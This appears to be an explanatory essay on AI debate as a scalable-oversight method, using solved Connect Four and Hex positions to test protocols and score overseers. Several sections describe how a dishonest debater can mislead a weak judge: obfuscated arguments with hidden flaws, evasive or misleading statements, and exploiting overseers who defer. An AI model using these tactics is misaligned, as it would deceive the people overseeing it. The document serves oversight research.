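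If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, these formulas express exactly the problems in *PSPACE*, which are those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. If both agents play optimally, a judge who can solve only problems in P on their own can therefore settle any question in PSPACE. PSPACE contains all of NP, and researchers widely believe it is much larger.

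Board games show why the limit is on memory. A program can find the exact value of a Connect Four position by trying every line in turn while storing only the current one, which has at most 42 moves. The search takes longer when there are more lines, but the memory it needs depends only on their length. The same is true of Hex. Go needs a limit on the number of turns because captures can prolong a game enormously. Irving and colleagues mention artificial games of more than $10^{47}$ moves.

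Stefan Reisch proved in 1981 that Hex is PSPACE-complete. Deciding who wins a Hex position is therefore a problem in PSPACE, so a debate can settle it, most obviously by playing the game out. The proof also means that a fast program can translate any PSPACE problem into a Hex position, on a large enough board, that the player to move wins exactly when the answer is "yes". So in principle, two perfect Hex players and a judge who can recognise an unbroken chain could settle every question that debate can settle.

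Reisch's result covers arbitrary positions on boards of every size. It does not apply to a single size such as 7×7, which has a fixed number of positions, or to the empty board, where strategy stealing gives the answer immediately. Experiments on solved boards can test how far real players fall short of the optimal play the theorem assumes, but they cannot test the theorem itself.

The judge may not have to read even one whole line. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits a judge must inspect. In its *cross-examination* method, Alice writes out the result of every step in a computation, Bob points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of $s$ simple steps, the judge inspects at most $\log_2 s+3$ bits, or about 23 for a million steps.

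The same idea would work for a table of Connect Four values. Alice fills in all 4.5 trillion entries, and Bob names one that contradicts the entries for the positions one move later. He needs 43 bits to name it, and the judge compares it with at most seven others. If the value of the starting position is wrong, the table must contain either such a contradiction or a wrong entry for a finished game, and the judge can check a finished game against the rules. But Bob has to find the error among trillions of entries, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both debaters are all-powerful.

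### Stopping the line early

If the agents play a line to the end, the judge only has to see who won. Every judge who knows the rules gives the same verdict, and the experiment measures only how well the agents play. Experimenters therefore stop the line after a set number of plies and ask the judge who is winning.

A line that stops before the game ends can still help the judge. As long as the agent whose claim is true (the honest side) makes no mistakes, the exact value stays the same along the line, so the judge faces the same question about a position closer to the end. After 12 of the 20 plies, a full proof of the win has $7^4$, or 2,401, lines left instead of 282 million, and the decisive threats may be visible on the board.

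However, the debaters can choose their moves with the judge's weaknesses in mind. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses a simplified debate in which every argument reveals one fact and the judge forms an estimate from the facts revealed. When both debaters play optimally, they take turns, one trying to raise the judge's final estimate and the other trying to lower it. A game program alternates between the two sides in the same way when it searches a few moves ahead and applies its own rough evaluation to the positions it reaches. A ten-ply debate between ideal players would thus be equivalent to a ten-ply search for the judge, but it would still rely on the judge's own evaluation of the final positions.

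Kovařík and Carey also prove that a debate of $N$ rounds reaches the truth if the answer depends on at most $N$ facts. The value of a mid-game position can depend on far more endings than one line of play reveals, so this result doesn't guarantee that a debate over a short line will reach the truth.

A longer line of play can make the verdict worse. Suppose that a judge misjudges one position in ten, at random. Asked directly about a position that the honest side has won, the judge is wrong 10% of the time. Now suppose that the dishonest side moves first and has seven moves, all leading to positions that the honest side still wins. It can pick a move that leads to a position the judge will misjudge, if there is one. The chance that there is at least one is $1-0.9^7$, or 52%.

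Game programmers have studied this effect, called search pathology, since the 1980s. According to *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013), searching deeper in a large class of games makes decisions more random unless the search reaches the end of the game. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) reports that the effect is strongest when there are many moves to choose from each turn, when neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and when the evaluation uses only a few distinct scores.

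Plaat notes that search pathology is uncommon in practice, probably because neighbouring positions in real games tend to have similar values. But a judge who may only answer "win" or "loss" has the coarsest possible scale, so experimenters have reason to ask for a probability and to try several stopping points. As a related check, Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If that opinion is still swinging back and forth at the end, the debate was too short or isn't working.

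Irving and colleagues also want agents to be able to admit ignorance. Alice may claim that a game can't be resolved within, say, 100 moves. The two then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins in time, he has refuted her. Irving and colleagues worry about the opposite failure, in which Alice should admit ignorance but doesn't, and Bob can't show it. Normally nobody would notice, but in Connect Four, a solver that reports the number of moves to the end of the game shows whether it can be decided within the limit.

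### When the honest side makes mistakes

The PSPACE result assumes optimal play, which no real agent achieves. Suppose the honest side has a won position, and each of its moves has an independent 1% chance of throwing away the win. It makes ten moves in a 20-ply line, so its chance of playing the line without a mistake is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. With a 5% error rate, the chance is only 60%. The chance also falls as games get longer. On an 11×11 Hex board, one player may have to make as many as 61 moves, and the chance of getting them all right is 54% even at a 1% error rate.

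In a completed game, the honest side should do somewhat better than these figures, because the dishonest side starts from a lost position. It can win only if the honest side makes a mistake and it then keeps its advantage. If the line is stopped before the game ends, the judge may correctly say who is winning the final position and still reach the wrong verdict on the original claim, because a mistake changed the value after the starting position.

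The assumption of independent errors probably makes debate look more reliable than it is. Players make most of their mistakes in difficult positions, and a dishonest opponent has good reason to steer towards them. Irving and colleagues want the agents to be about equally strong, since a much stronger agent may be able to tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Training one model against a copy of itself keeps the two sides about equal. Irving and colleagues leave open whether agents that play *nearly* optimally are also nearly honest.

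### Flaws that neither side can find

Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to show how a debate can break up a huge calculation. Alice states how many primes there are below some large number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong. Bob says which half is wrong, and they keep splitting the range this way until the judge only has to check whether a single number is prime. Bob has to know which half is wrong every time, which is easy if he has unlimited computing power and can count the primes himself.

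If Bob has limited computing power, he may know that Alice's argument contains a mistake but not where it is. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem* in *Debate update*. For example, suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors may be far too hard for either agent. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and states that no range contains one. Bob knows that at least one of her statements is false, but if he could say which, he could factor the number. He has to guess, Alice splits the range he picks, and the judge almost always ends up checking a true statement.

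Barnes and Christiano consider this example unrealistic, because Alice's argument looks suspicious. Their main evidence comes from people debating physics problems. Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and saw no way to tell these arguments from honest ones. The dishonest debater picks a plausible sub-claim that would support the answer and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then defends it in the same way. After many rounds, the false steps are hard to find. The honest debater can say that the argument must contain a flaw, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument.

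This undermines the PSPACE guarantee for real agents. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can essentially trust only answers whose full proof a debater could have written out.

Hex offers a similar case. Suppose a dishonest agent claims that the second player wins on an empty 11×11 board, so all 121 opening moves lose. Strategy stealing proves that at least one of these 121 statements is false, but not which one. To win the debate, the honest agent has to pick a winning opening and then play the rest of the game correctly. Strong players would open near the centre and probably win, so in practice this flaw is easier to exploit than the one in the factoring example.

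### Protocols for obfuscated arguments

In an early answer, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the honest debater needs only polynomial computing time but has to write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this written argument can be impossibly long even when the AI's own reasoning was short.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two debaters different roles. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim, states whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and defends it in the next round. She earns a reward proportional to Bob's error, but only if she named the direction correctly.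 The judge decides the last sub-claim.

Suppose Alice splits the possible factors into $q$ ranges, one of which contains a factor. Bob gives each of her statements a $1/q$ chance of being false. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will usually pick a true statement. Bob's estimate for that statement is off by only $1/q$, so she earns very little. By contrast, the older kind of debate favoured Alice when neither side understood the argument.

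The protocol guarantees that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average reward low using not much more computing power than she has. The bound on his effort contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is already about two million for seven sub-claims, so $q$ has to stay small. The protocol also guarantees that an honest Alice can always win if her argument is *stable*. An argument is $\rho$-stable if errors with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in each sub-claim can change the conclusion with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. Honest arguments that are too unstable lose because the protocol cannot distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

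The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. The July 2026 version corrects it, but the guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's strategy depends on hers.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed both limitations with a simpler protocol. Alice again splits her claim into sub-claims and states an answer to each. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit $\rho$, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities given by the same calculation, and the debate continues with that sub-claim.

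For example, Alice argues that most published papers on a question support her, and lists two thirds of them as doing so. If the majority is against her, she has listed at least a sixth of all the papers falsely. A paper Bob picks at random from her list then has at least a $\frac{1/6}{2/3}=\frac14$ chance of being one of these, and the sensitivity is 4. If she lists only 50 papers out of 99, one false listing can change the result, and Bob may have to check all 50.

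If Alice's original answer is wrong, $d$ rounds of this expose her with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$, so about $\rho^d$ repetitions are enough to catch her reliably. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses the judge's verdicts but no knowledge of how the judge reaches them.

Claims about games are the bad case for both protocols. Alice's claim of a forced win holds only if every possible reply by Bob fails, so one good reply overturns it. Li and colleagues calculate that a claim that requires all $n$ of its sub-claims to be true has sensitivity $n$. With seven replies on each of Bob's ten turns, choosing replies at random might expose a false claim only once in $7^{10}$ attempts. The full proof has the same number of lines, about 282 million, so the debate would save no work over checking them all. A limit below seven would not help, because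 it would also reject true claims of a forced win.

Debate on a board saves work only because Bob can choose better than at random. A strong player often sees which reply refutes a claim, and Li and colleagues point out that the original PSPACE result relies on Bob being able to identify the flawed sub-claims. Tests with language models on code and logic puzzles fit this. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims.

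A judge can also save work by using the structure of the game. If Black has joined two opposite sides of a Hex board with ten bridges that share no empty cells, a judge can confirm the win by inspecting ten pairs of cells, without following any line of play. Agents that argued in terms of virtual connections such as bridges, and not just moves, could give a weak judge proofs it can check.

### Which assumptions a solved board can test

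A solver can measure the honest side's error rate by comparing the position's exact value before and after each of that side's moves. It can also show whether the errors cluster in certain kinds of position. When a judge gives the wrong verdict on a stopped line, the exact value of the final position shows whether the judge misread the board or the honest side had already given up a winning position.

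An experimenter can test the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie by giving one agent the false side of positions whose values are known and counting how often the judge believes it. To study obfuscation, the experimenter can use the solver to count the replies that refute each false claim. Bob should find a refutation more easily when three of seven replies work than when only one does. If he still misses the only refutation after the experimenter tells him one exists, the position has the main feature of an obfuscated argument. Connect Four and 7×7 Hex both allow these tests, but checking an admission of ignorance requires distances, which the Hex solver used by Boige and colleagues doesn't report.

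Stable arguments do not arise naturally in a game, but an experimenter could construct them. For example, Alice might claim that Black wins most of a set of 99 positions and list 66 of them as wins. The solver can mark every sub-claim true or false, and the sensitivity is 4, as in the published papers' example. This test would show whether real agents can follow the new protocols and whether Bob catches false claims as often as the theory predicts. It would not show whether arguments about medicine or AI research can be broken into equally stable parts.

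Solved boards also leave out the difficulties of language, because a move on a board has only one meaning. In the human debates that Barnes and Christiano ran, dishonest debaters gave evasive answers, used ambiguous words and made true statements with misleading implications. The theory also treats the human verdict on the last sub-claim as correct by definition. The rules of a game can justify that assumption for a finished position, but no solver can test it for questions where human judgment is the only standard.

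## Choosing test positions and scoring the overseer

A solver can mark every verdict an overseer gives, but the resulting percentage means little unless we know which positions the experimenter picked. For example, *Connect-4* (Tromp, 1995) is a public set of 67,557 solved positions for testing machine-learning programs. Each position is eight plies into the game, with no winner yet and no forced next move. By Tromp's labels, the first player wins 44,473 of them, loses 16,635 and draws 6,449. A program that always answers "win" is therefore right 65.8% of the time. *The Weighted Tsetlin Machine* (2019) reports 82.5% accuracy for a classifier built from logical rules, which eliminates only about half the errors made by always answering "win".

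### Base rates

The *base rate* is the share of positions with each value. In Connect Four, it favours the player about to move. In Böck's table, that player wins 68% of the unfinished positions after eight plies and 73% after 20, and the share stays between 55% and 74% from the second ply to the twenty-second. An overseer who knows only that having the move is an advantage will therefore beat a coin toss on almost any sample.

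The experimenter can remove this advantage by drawing equal numbers of won and lost positions. If the overseer is judging an agent's claims, the experimenter also needs to balance true and false claims, along with any cues that could distinguish them. If half the claims are false but most of the false ones say that the second player wins, an overseer could score well by distrusting claims that the second player wins. *Confirmation bias* describes a precaution against this in an experiment with two-choice questions. The correct choice was "A" exactly half the time, both among the questions the model got right and among those it got wrong. In a board game, the colour of the supposed winner and the side to move need to be balanced in the same way across true and false claims.

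The drawback of balancing is that an overseer who expects half of all claims to be false will be more suspicious than one whose agent is usually right. To learn how overseers behave with a reliable agent, an experimenter has to keep the natural proportions and correct for them in the scoring.

### Where the positions come from

The easiest way to collect positions is to have two players choose legal moves at random. Some of the resulting positions are ones that no sensible player would reach. Boige and colleagues found such positions very diverse but mostly from early in the game, since random games tend to end quickly. Random players also miss immediate wins, so in some positions the overseer only needs to spot three in a row.

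A second source is near-optimal play, in which the solver plays against itself but makes a random move with some small probability $\varepsilon$. The resulting positions look more like those in real games. The occasional mistakes are essential because perfect play never changes the value, so without them every position in a Connect Four game that starts from an empty board would be a win for the first player.

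*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) assigns each player in each game an error probability from a list running from 0 to 50%. Some games therefore pair two careful players, and others pair a perfect player with one who moves at random half the time. This covers a wider range of positions than a single value of $\varepsilon$.

The third source is the agent's own games, which contain the positions an overseer would meet when supervising that agent. However, two agents will visit different positions, so their scores are comparable only if the experimenter pools the games and tests both agents on the same sample. Another problem is that without a random element, all games between the same two agents are identical, as Neumann and Gros (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*.

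### Two games with exact scores

Boige and colleagues' comparison of a simple training method with AlphaZero on Connect Four and 7×7 Hex is the fullest recent example of how to build and use such test sets.

For Connect Four they collected 1,500 positions from random play and another 1,500 from near-optimal play. They sorted each set by the number of moves already played, which shows the phase of the game, and by the number still to come under perfect play, which is a rough measure of difficulty:

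| Moves played | Under 14 to come | 14 to 28 to come | 28 or more to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 or fewer | easy opening | medium opening | hard opening |
| 14 to 28 | easy middlegame | medium middlegame | none |
| 28 or more | easy endgame | none | none |

Three combinations are missing because the board holds only 42 discs. Boige and colleagues then sampled to balance the groups, a method known as *stratification*. Without it, the early positions that random play produces would have dominated the average. But the balanced average no longer describes any natural mix of positions, so the scores for each group matter more than the overall average, and they report them separately.

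They could not do this for Hex because its solver, which is slower, gives only the outcome and not the number of moves left. They used a single set of 445 positions from random play.

They also needed openings for whole games. For Connect Four they used 406 of the 1,120 positions that can arise after four plies. For Hex they used 128 positions after two plies, 64 of them wins and 64 losses.

On these sets they took three kinds of measurement. *Value error* is the average distance between a program's estimate $V$ and the exact value, over the $n$ positions in the test set:

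$$\text{value error}=\frac1n\sum_{s}\bigl|V^*(s)-V(s)\bigr|$$

*Regret* is the exact value a player loses by choosing a move $a$ instead of a best one. Leaving out the terms for rewards and discounting, it is

$$\text{regret}(s,a)=V^*(s)-\bigl[-V^*(s_a)\bigr]$$

where $s_a$ is again the position after the move. Turning a win into a draw costs 1 and turning it into a loss costs 2. Choosing among several winning moves costs nothing, whichever one the player picks. A program can have a large value error and no regret. If all its estimates are too high by 0.3, it still ranks the moves correctly.

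The third measurement comes from complete games against the solver. The *error rate* is the share of games in which the program gets a worse result than the opening's exact value. This test is harsher than regret on single positions because a perfect opponent exploits every mistake that changes the result. For Connect Four, Boige and colleagues also counted *blunders*, meaning moves that go straight from a won position to a lost one. In Hex a lost position can't get worse, so a game can count as an error only if the program starts from the winning side. Because the openings are evenly split between winning and losing sides, a program that lost every game would have an error rate of about 50%.

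Boige and colleagues were testing approximate value iteration, which uses no tree search in training. The network evaluates the positions one move ahead and is trained to predict the best of those values for the current position. They trained 20 copies of this network and compared them with AlphaZero programs that ran between 32 and 512 simulations per move, training five copies at each setting.

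The simpler method had a lower value error than AlphaZero in both games, at every AlphaZero setting. In Connect Four, its regret and error rate were close to those of the best AlphaZero programs, and in Hex, both were lower than those of any AlphaZero program. It needed at most seven network evaluations to choose a move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex, while the strongest AlphaZero program used 512. When Boige and colleagues replaced the value estimates in AlphaZero's search with those of the simpler method, the error rate fell at every search budget.

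They also played the two methods against each other, scoring a win as +1 and a loss as −1. In Hex the simpler method averaged 0.38 ± 0.09 against the strongest AlphaZero program, but in Connect Four it averaged −0.09 ± 0.04. So in Connect Four, the program that judged positions more accurately was the slightly weaker player. Participants in an oversight experiment are likely to show the same mismatch between judging and playing, so if the overseer's task is to judge positions, a match rating is only indirect evidence of how well the overseer will do it.

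The 95% intervals in these results show how much the scores vary between training runs. Every run used the same test positions, so the intervals don't account for the chance that a different set of 445 Hex positions would have led to a different conclusion.

Boige and colleagues also had exact values for a family of games they generated with the values built in. They had no solver for Othello or 9×9 Go. In those games, the simple one-move player lost its matches against another program, MiniZero, but MiniZero was stronger when it used that player's value estimates instead of its own.

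### The same networks on different positions

Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents of many sizes on Connect Four. Playing strength rose steadily with network size, until the largest agents came within ten Elo points of a perfect player. They then tested the networks on positions from random games, measuring $(z-v)^2$, the first term of AlphaZero's training loss, where $z$ is the exact value from Pons's solver and $v$ is the network's predicted value. This loss hardly changed with size, falling a little and then rising again. Their baseline was a network that predicts a draw for every position, whose loss is the share of positions that are not draws.

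The networks' move probabilities improved with size but stayed far from the solver's, and those of the smaller agents were worse than assigning equal probability to every legal move. Part of the reason may be that Neumann and Gros counted only the fastest wins as correct in won positions, so an agent scored worse for preferring a slower win. They concluded that loss on solver-labelled positions is a poor predictor of strength.

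Two years later, Neumann and Gros reached a different result in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, using positions from games the agents had played in training. On these positions, larger networks had clearly lower loss against the solver's values, which they describe as directly related to better performance.

The two findings are compatible. Both studies used the same trained Connect Four networks, the same solver and the same value-loss formula, so the choice of positions is the most likely explanation for the difference. An AlphaZero agent learns from games between competent players. A larger network uses its extra capacity on positions that occur in such games, and a sample from random play contains few of them. The agents can be nearly perfect in matches because they steer the game toward positions like those they trained on.

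Random positions can still be useful for comparing programs. Boige and colleagues found that AlphaZero's value error on the stratified random set fell as its search budget rose. But an experimenter who measures the agent on random positions could badly underestimate its lead over the overseer in real games. It is safest to measure both on the positions the oversight experiment will use, and to report results for random and realistic positions separately.

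### Common positions and memorised openings

Every Connect Four game starts from the same empty board and then branches, so a few early positions turn up constantly and most later ones hardly ever. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* found that the frequencies follow a simple rule. If we rank positions from the most to the least common, the one at rank $n$ appears with frequency

$$S(n)\propto\frac{1}{n^{\alpha}}$$

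with $\alpha$ between about 0.8 and 1. With $\alpha=1$, the hundredth most common position turns up a hundredth as often as the commonest. Linguists know this pattern as Zipf's law, after the frequencies of words. It arises from the branching of the game and appears even when both players move at random.

In Connect Four, the agents' value estimates are most accurate on the positions that take a solver longest. These are the most common positions, which come early, with most of the game still ahead. Solving time falls exponentially with frequency rank, yet the agents' estimates get worse as positions get rarer. The agents seem to learn positions in order of frequency, whatever their difficulty.

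Solving time is therefore a poor measure of how hard a position is for a trained agent. A position that Boige and colleagues class as a "hard opening" may be one the agent has seen thousands of times. A human overseer has not had that practice, so the agent's advantage may be wide in the opening and narrower in an unfamiliar middlegame, where neither can rely on memory. Reporting only the average over all phases would hide this difference.

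Repeated openings also make a sample less informative. AlphaZero usually picks a move with probability proportional to $N^{1/T}$, where $N is the number of times the search tried the move and $T$ is the *temperature*. When $T$ is near zero, the agent nearly always plays the move the search tried most. At temperatures below 0.05, a small set of repeated games accounted for 75–90% of the positions the agents visited. A thousand positions drawn from such games would mostly test the same few lines of play.

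Raising the temperature adds variety, and up to about 0.5 it did not change the probability that an agent plays a move preserving the best available result. Above that, the probability fell. In their earlier study, Neumann and Gros used 0.25 for matches, and at most about 5% of the games were repeats.

### Duplicates and positions with one good move

Different playthroughs of a game can produce equivalent positions. Reflecting a Connect Four board from left to right doesn't change who wins, and neither does rotating a Hex board by 180 degrees. A Go board has eight such symmetries. Counting both a position and its mirror image makes a sample look bigger than it is. If one is in the training data and the other is in the test, the agent may have learned the answer in training.

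*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* removes duplicates up to mirror symmetry, both within each set of positions and between the training and test sets. It also takes at most one position per game for each test set, since neighbouring positions in a game are usually similar. Counting conventions vary, though. *Semi-Strongly solved* merges symmetrical positions in 6×6 Othello but counts mirror images separately in Connect Four. Anyone comparing two test sets needs to check which convention each follows.

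Many positions are also uninformative because every move leads to the same result. Some test sets keep only positions where the choice of move affects the result. *Connect-4 Pons-labelled policy eval*, by davidquarel, provides 6,705 such positions for ARENA, a training course in AI safety research. They are 2 to 36 plies into the game, and in each one the player to move could make a move that gives up the best available result. In one example, 32 plies in, one of the five legal moves wins and the other four lose.

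A position like that is a demanding test of an agent. It is also a clean test of oversight, because the solver can identify exactly why a false claim about the winning move is wrong. A player who moves at random finds the winning move one time in five. In a position where four of seven moves keep the win, that player succeeds 57% of the time, so a score for choosing moves needs to be reported with the score for random moves on the same positions.

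Selecting positions where the choice of move matters removes all lost positions, because every move in a lost position loses. The diffusion-model paper has a hard test set of 1,000 positions, chosen so that neither player has an immediate win to take or block, and 936 of them are won for the player to move. This imbalance doesn't matter when the task is to find a move that keeps the win, but an overseer asked who is winning could score 93.6% by always answering "the player to move". On such a set it makes more sense to have the agent name a move and ask the overseer whether that move keeps the win, because the experimenter can then balance the true and false claims.

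The paper also reports a very simple baseline player that wins immediately if it can, otherwise blocks an immediate win by the opponent, and otherwise plays the most central column available. Leaving out positions with immediate wins or threats prevents this player from succeeding by its first two rules. The same filter suits an oversight experiment, since even a beginner can judge a position with an immediate win without help.

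A position's difficulty depends on the player. *Automatic Generation of Alternative Starting Positions for Simple Traditional Board Games* (2014) grades positions as easy, medium or hard for a player who looks a given number of moves ahead. On a 5×5 Connect Four board, it found positions of all three grades for players who look one, two or three moves ahead, against an opponent who looks three ahead. An oversight experiment could similarly measure how often the overseer judges each kind of position correctly alone, then concentrate on the kinds where its accuracy is close to chance.

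### The overseer who always agrees

Suppose an agent judges 950 of 1,000 positions correctly. An overseer who accepts all of the agent's claims is then 95% accurate but catches none of its 50 errors.

The table compares this overseer with three others:

| Overseer | Errors caught, of 50 | Correct claims rejected, of 950 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 50% |
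| tosses a coin | 25 | 475 | 50.0% | 50% |
| checks, with many false alarms | 30 | 57 | 92.3% | 77% |
| checks, with few false alarms | 30 | 19 | 96.1% | 79% |

The third overseer catches 30 errors but has lower accuracy than the one who catches none. Compared with accepting everything, each error caught adds one correct verdict and each false alarm removes one. Checking therefore raises accuracy only if more than half of the overseer's rejections are correct, which is hard when 19 out of 20 claims are true.

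*Balanced accuracy* gives correct and incorrect claims equal weight:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac12\left(\frac{\text{correct claims accepted}}{\text{all correct claims}}+\frac{\text{wrong claims rejected}}{\text{all wrong claims}}\right)$$

Accepting everything and tossing a coin both score 50%, and both of the overseers who check do much better. Reporting the two fractions separately is still useful, because whether catching 30 errors is worth 57 false alarms depends on how much harm a missed error and a false alarm each do, and a single score fixes those weights in advance.

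Another common measure, the F1 score, combines the share of the overseer's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives that the overseer finds. The result depends on what counts as positive. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), which collects worked solutions with errors marked by experts, treats a correct solution as the positive case. The overseer in the example, who accepts everything, gets an F1 score of 0.97 by that convention, but zero if errors are the positive case.

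Deference also occurs in practice. In the main experiment in *Confirmation bias*, 106 people each assessed a language model's answers to 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The model was right 75% of the time. After about 20 minutes of online research per question, participants were right 74% of the time, and those who also received the model's research guidance were right 73% of the time. They would have done slightly better by agreeing with every answer. On average, the research raised their confidence in the model's wrong answers.

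### Comparing help with no help

An experiment that scores an oversight protocol needs two baselines, the overseer's accuracy when judging alone and their accuracy if they always agreed with the agent. Suppose an overseer judges 65% of positions correctly alone and 92.3% of the same positions correctly with the protocol. That is a gain of 27.3 points over judging alone, but accepting every claim from the agent in the example would have gained 30 points.

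Scoring higher than both the overseer alone and the agent alone doesn't prove real oversight. Suppose an overseer can solve 40% of the positions without help and knows which ones they are. It answers those itself and accepts the agent's claim on the rest without evaluating any arguments. If the agent is right on 95% of each group, total accuracy is 40% + 0.95 × 60%, or 97%, which is higher than either achieves alone.

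*Confirmation bias* presents evidence that this happened in the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, where people using a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot alone and unaided people. On the factual questions, conversations that ended in a correct answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 human turns against 5.6, and participants did best when they didn't talk to the model at all. This is consistent with people relying on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't. The pattern did not appear on the questions about long stories, which participants could rarely answer alone.

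This strategy gets less useful as the agent improves, because the agent's remaining errors tend to be in positions the overseer can't solve. Balanced accuracy doesn't reveal the strategy either. In the example, the overseer scores 70% by catching 20 of the 50 errors and rejecting no correct claims. On a solved board, the experimenter can fix this by first testing overseers alone, then scoring the protocol on the kinds of positions they couldn't judge.

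### Probabilities instead of verdicts

An overseer who gives a probability provides more information than one who says yes or no. A set of probabilities is *calibrated* if the claims given 80% are true 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The solver makes calibration easy to check.

Calibration alone can't detect deference. In the running example, an overseer who assigns 95% to every claim is perfectly calibrated and still can't tell a good claim from a bad one. The *Brier score* takes both qualities into account. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability $p$ and the truth $y$, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

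$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. An overseer that always says 100% scores 0.05, and one that always says 95% scores 0.0475. An overseer with some real ability to tell true claims from false ones can score lower. Logarithmic scores penalize confident mistakes much more heavily, and a single wrong verdict at 100% makes the score infinite. The analysis in *Confirmation bias* avoided this by limiting all probabilities to between 1% and 99%.

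### What an agent gains by telling the truth

The measures so far describe how accurate the overseer is. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that a protocol should be scored by how much it rewards honesty. Their *agent score difference* comes from running the protocol twice on each question, once with the agent arguing for the true answer and once for the false one:

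$$\text{ASD}=\log p_{\text{true}}-\log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability the overseer gives to the true answer after hearing the agent defend it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability it gives to the false answer after hearing the agent defend that. The two come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. If the overseer believes an honest agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference $\ln p_{\text{true}} - \ln p_{\text{false}}$ is about 0.29, so an agent that wants to be believed does slightly better by telling the truth.

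An overseer who believes everything assigns a probability of 1 in both runs and scores zero, but would still have high accuracy whenever the agent is usually honest. When Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which side of a maths question to argue, it picked the correct side over 90% of the time, so an overseer who accepted every answer would have been right just as often.

The overseer working alone also gets a score on this scale, because an agent rewarded according to the overseer's existing belief has a reason to agree with it. In practice, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer a version based on squared errors, which can't become infinite. Their formula simplifies to $2(p_{\text{true}}-p_{\text{false}})$, so the highest possible score is 2.

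In a test on 100 grade-school maths problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge, debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format, and the judge alone scored 1.24. Consultancy, where the judge questions a single agent, scored only 0.28 to 0.37, because the conversation made the judge easier to mislead than when it worked alone. Debate's lead over the unaided judge is small for a sample of 100 questions, but consultancy's shortfall is large.

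Solved boards suit this measure well. The solver determines which of two opposing claims about each position is true, and the experimenter instructs the agent to defend one and then the other. Base rates no longer matter, because every position contributes one true claim and one false one. However, the measure shows only how the overseer responds to false claims the agent was told to make, and an agent that chose to lie might lie more skilfully. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also suggest looking at the worst cases as well as the average, since a single successful lie could do great harm. With thousands of solved positions, an experimenter can search for the ones where the false claim is more convincing than the true one.

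An overseer may correctly reject a claim for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues therefore score both whether the judge correctly calls a solution flawed and whether the judge finds the actual error. They needed experts to mark the errors and a language model to compare the judge's explanation with the expert's. In a solved game, the experimenter can ask the overseer to name the reply that refutes the agent's claim, then check that reply with the solver. An overseer who rejects a false claim but names a reply that doesn't refute it has probably made a lucky guess.

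### How many positions are enough

If an overseer's true accuracy is $p$ and the test uses $n$ independent positions, about 95% of samples will give a result within

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

of the true figure. For the 445 Hex positions of Boige and colleagues and an accuracy of 80%, this comes to 3.7 percentage points. A measured 80% is therefore compatible with anything from about 76% to 84%. With 1,500 Connect Four positions the margin is 2 points, but for one of six equal groups of 250 it is 5.

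The margin of error is much wider for the catch rate, which is the figure that matters most. In the earlier example, the overseer caught 30 of 50 errors, or 60%. Only those 50 positions count toward the catch rate, so its margin is almost 14 points, even though the whole test had 1,000 positions. Measuring a catch rate of about 80% to within 4 points requires about 385 errors. If the agent errs on one position in 20, the experimenter needs about 7,700 positions, which take around five days to solve at a minute per Hex position. It takes less computation to choose more positions on which the agent is wrong and then give them less weight when estimating overall accuracy.

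Two protocols should be compared on the same positions. Suppose one is correct on about 80% of the 445 Hex positions and the other on about 84%. If each had its own sample, the margin of error on the difference would be 5 points, so the 4-point lead could easily be luck. On a shared sample, positions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If only the better protocol is correct on 30 positions and only the other is correct on 12, the lead is still 4 points but the margin of error falls to 2.8.

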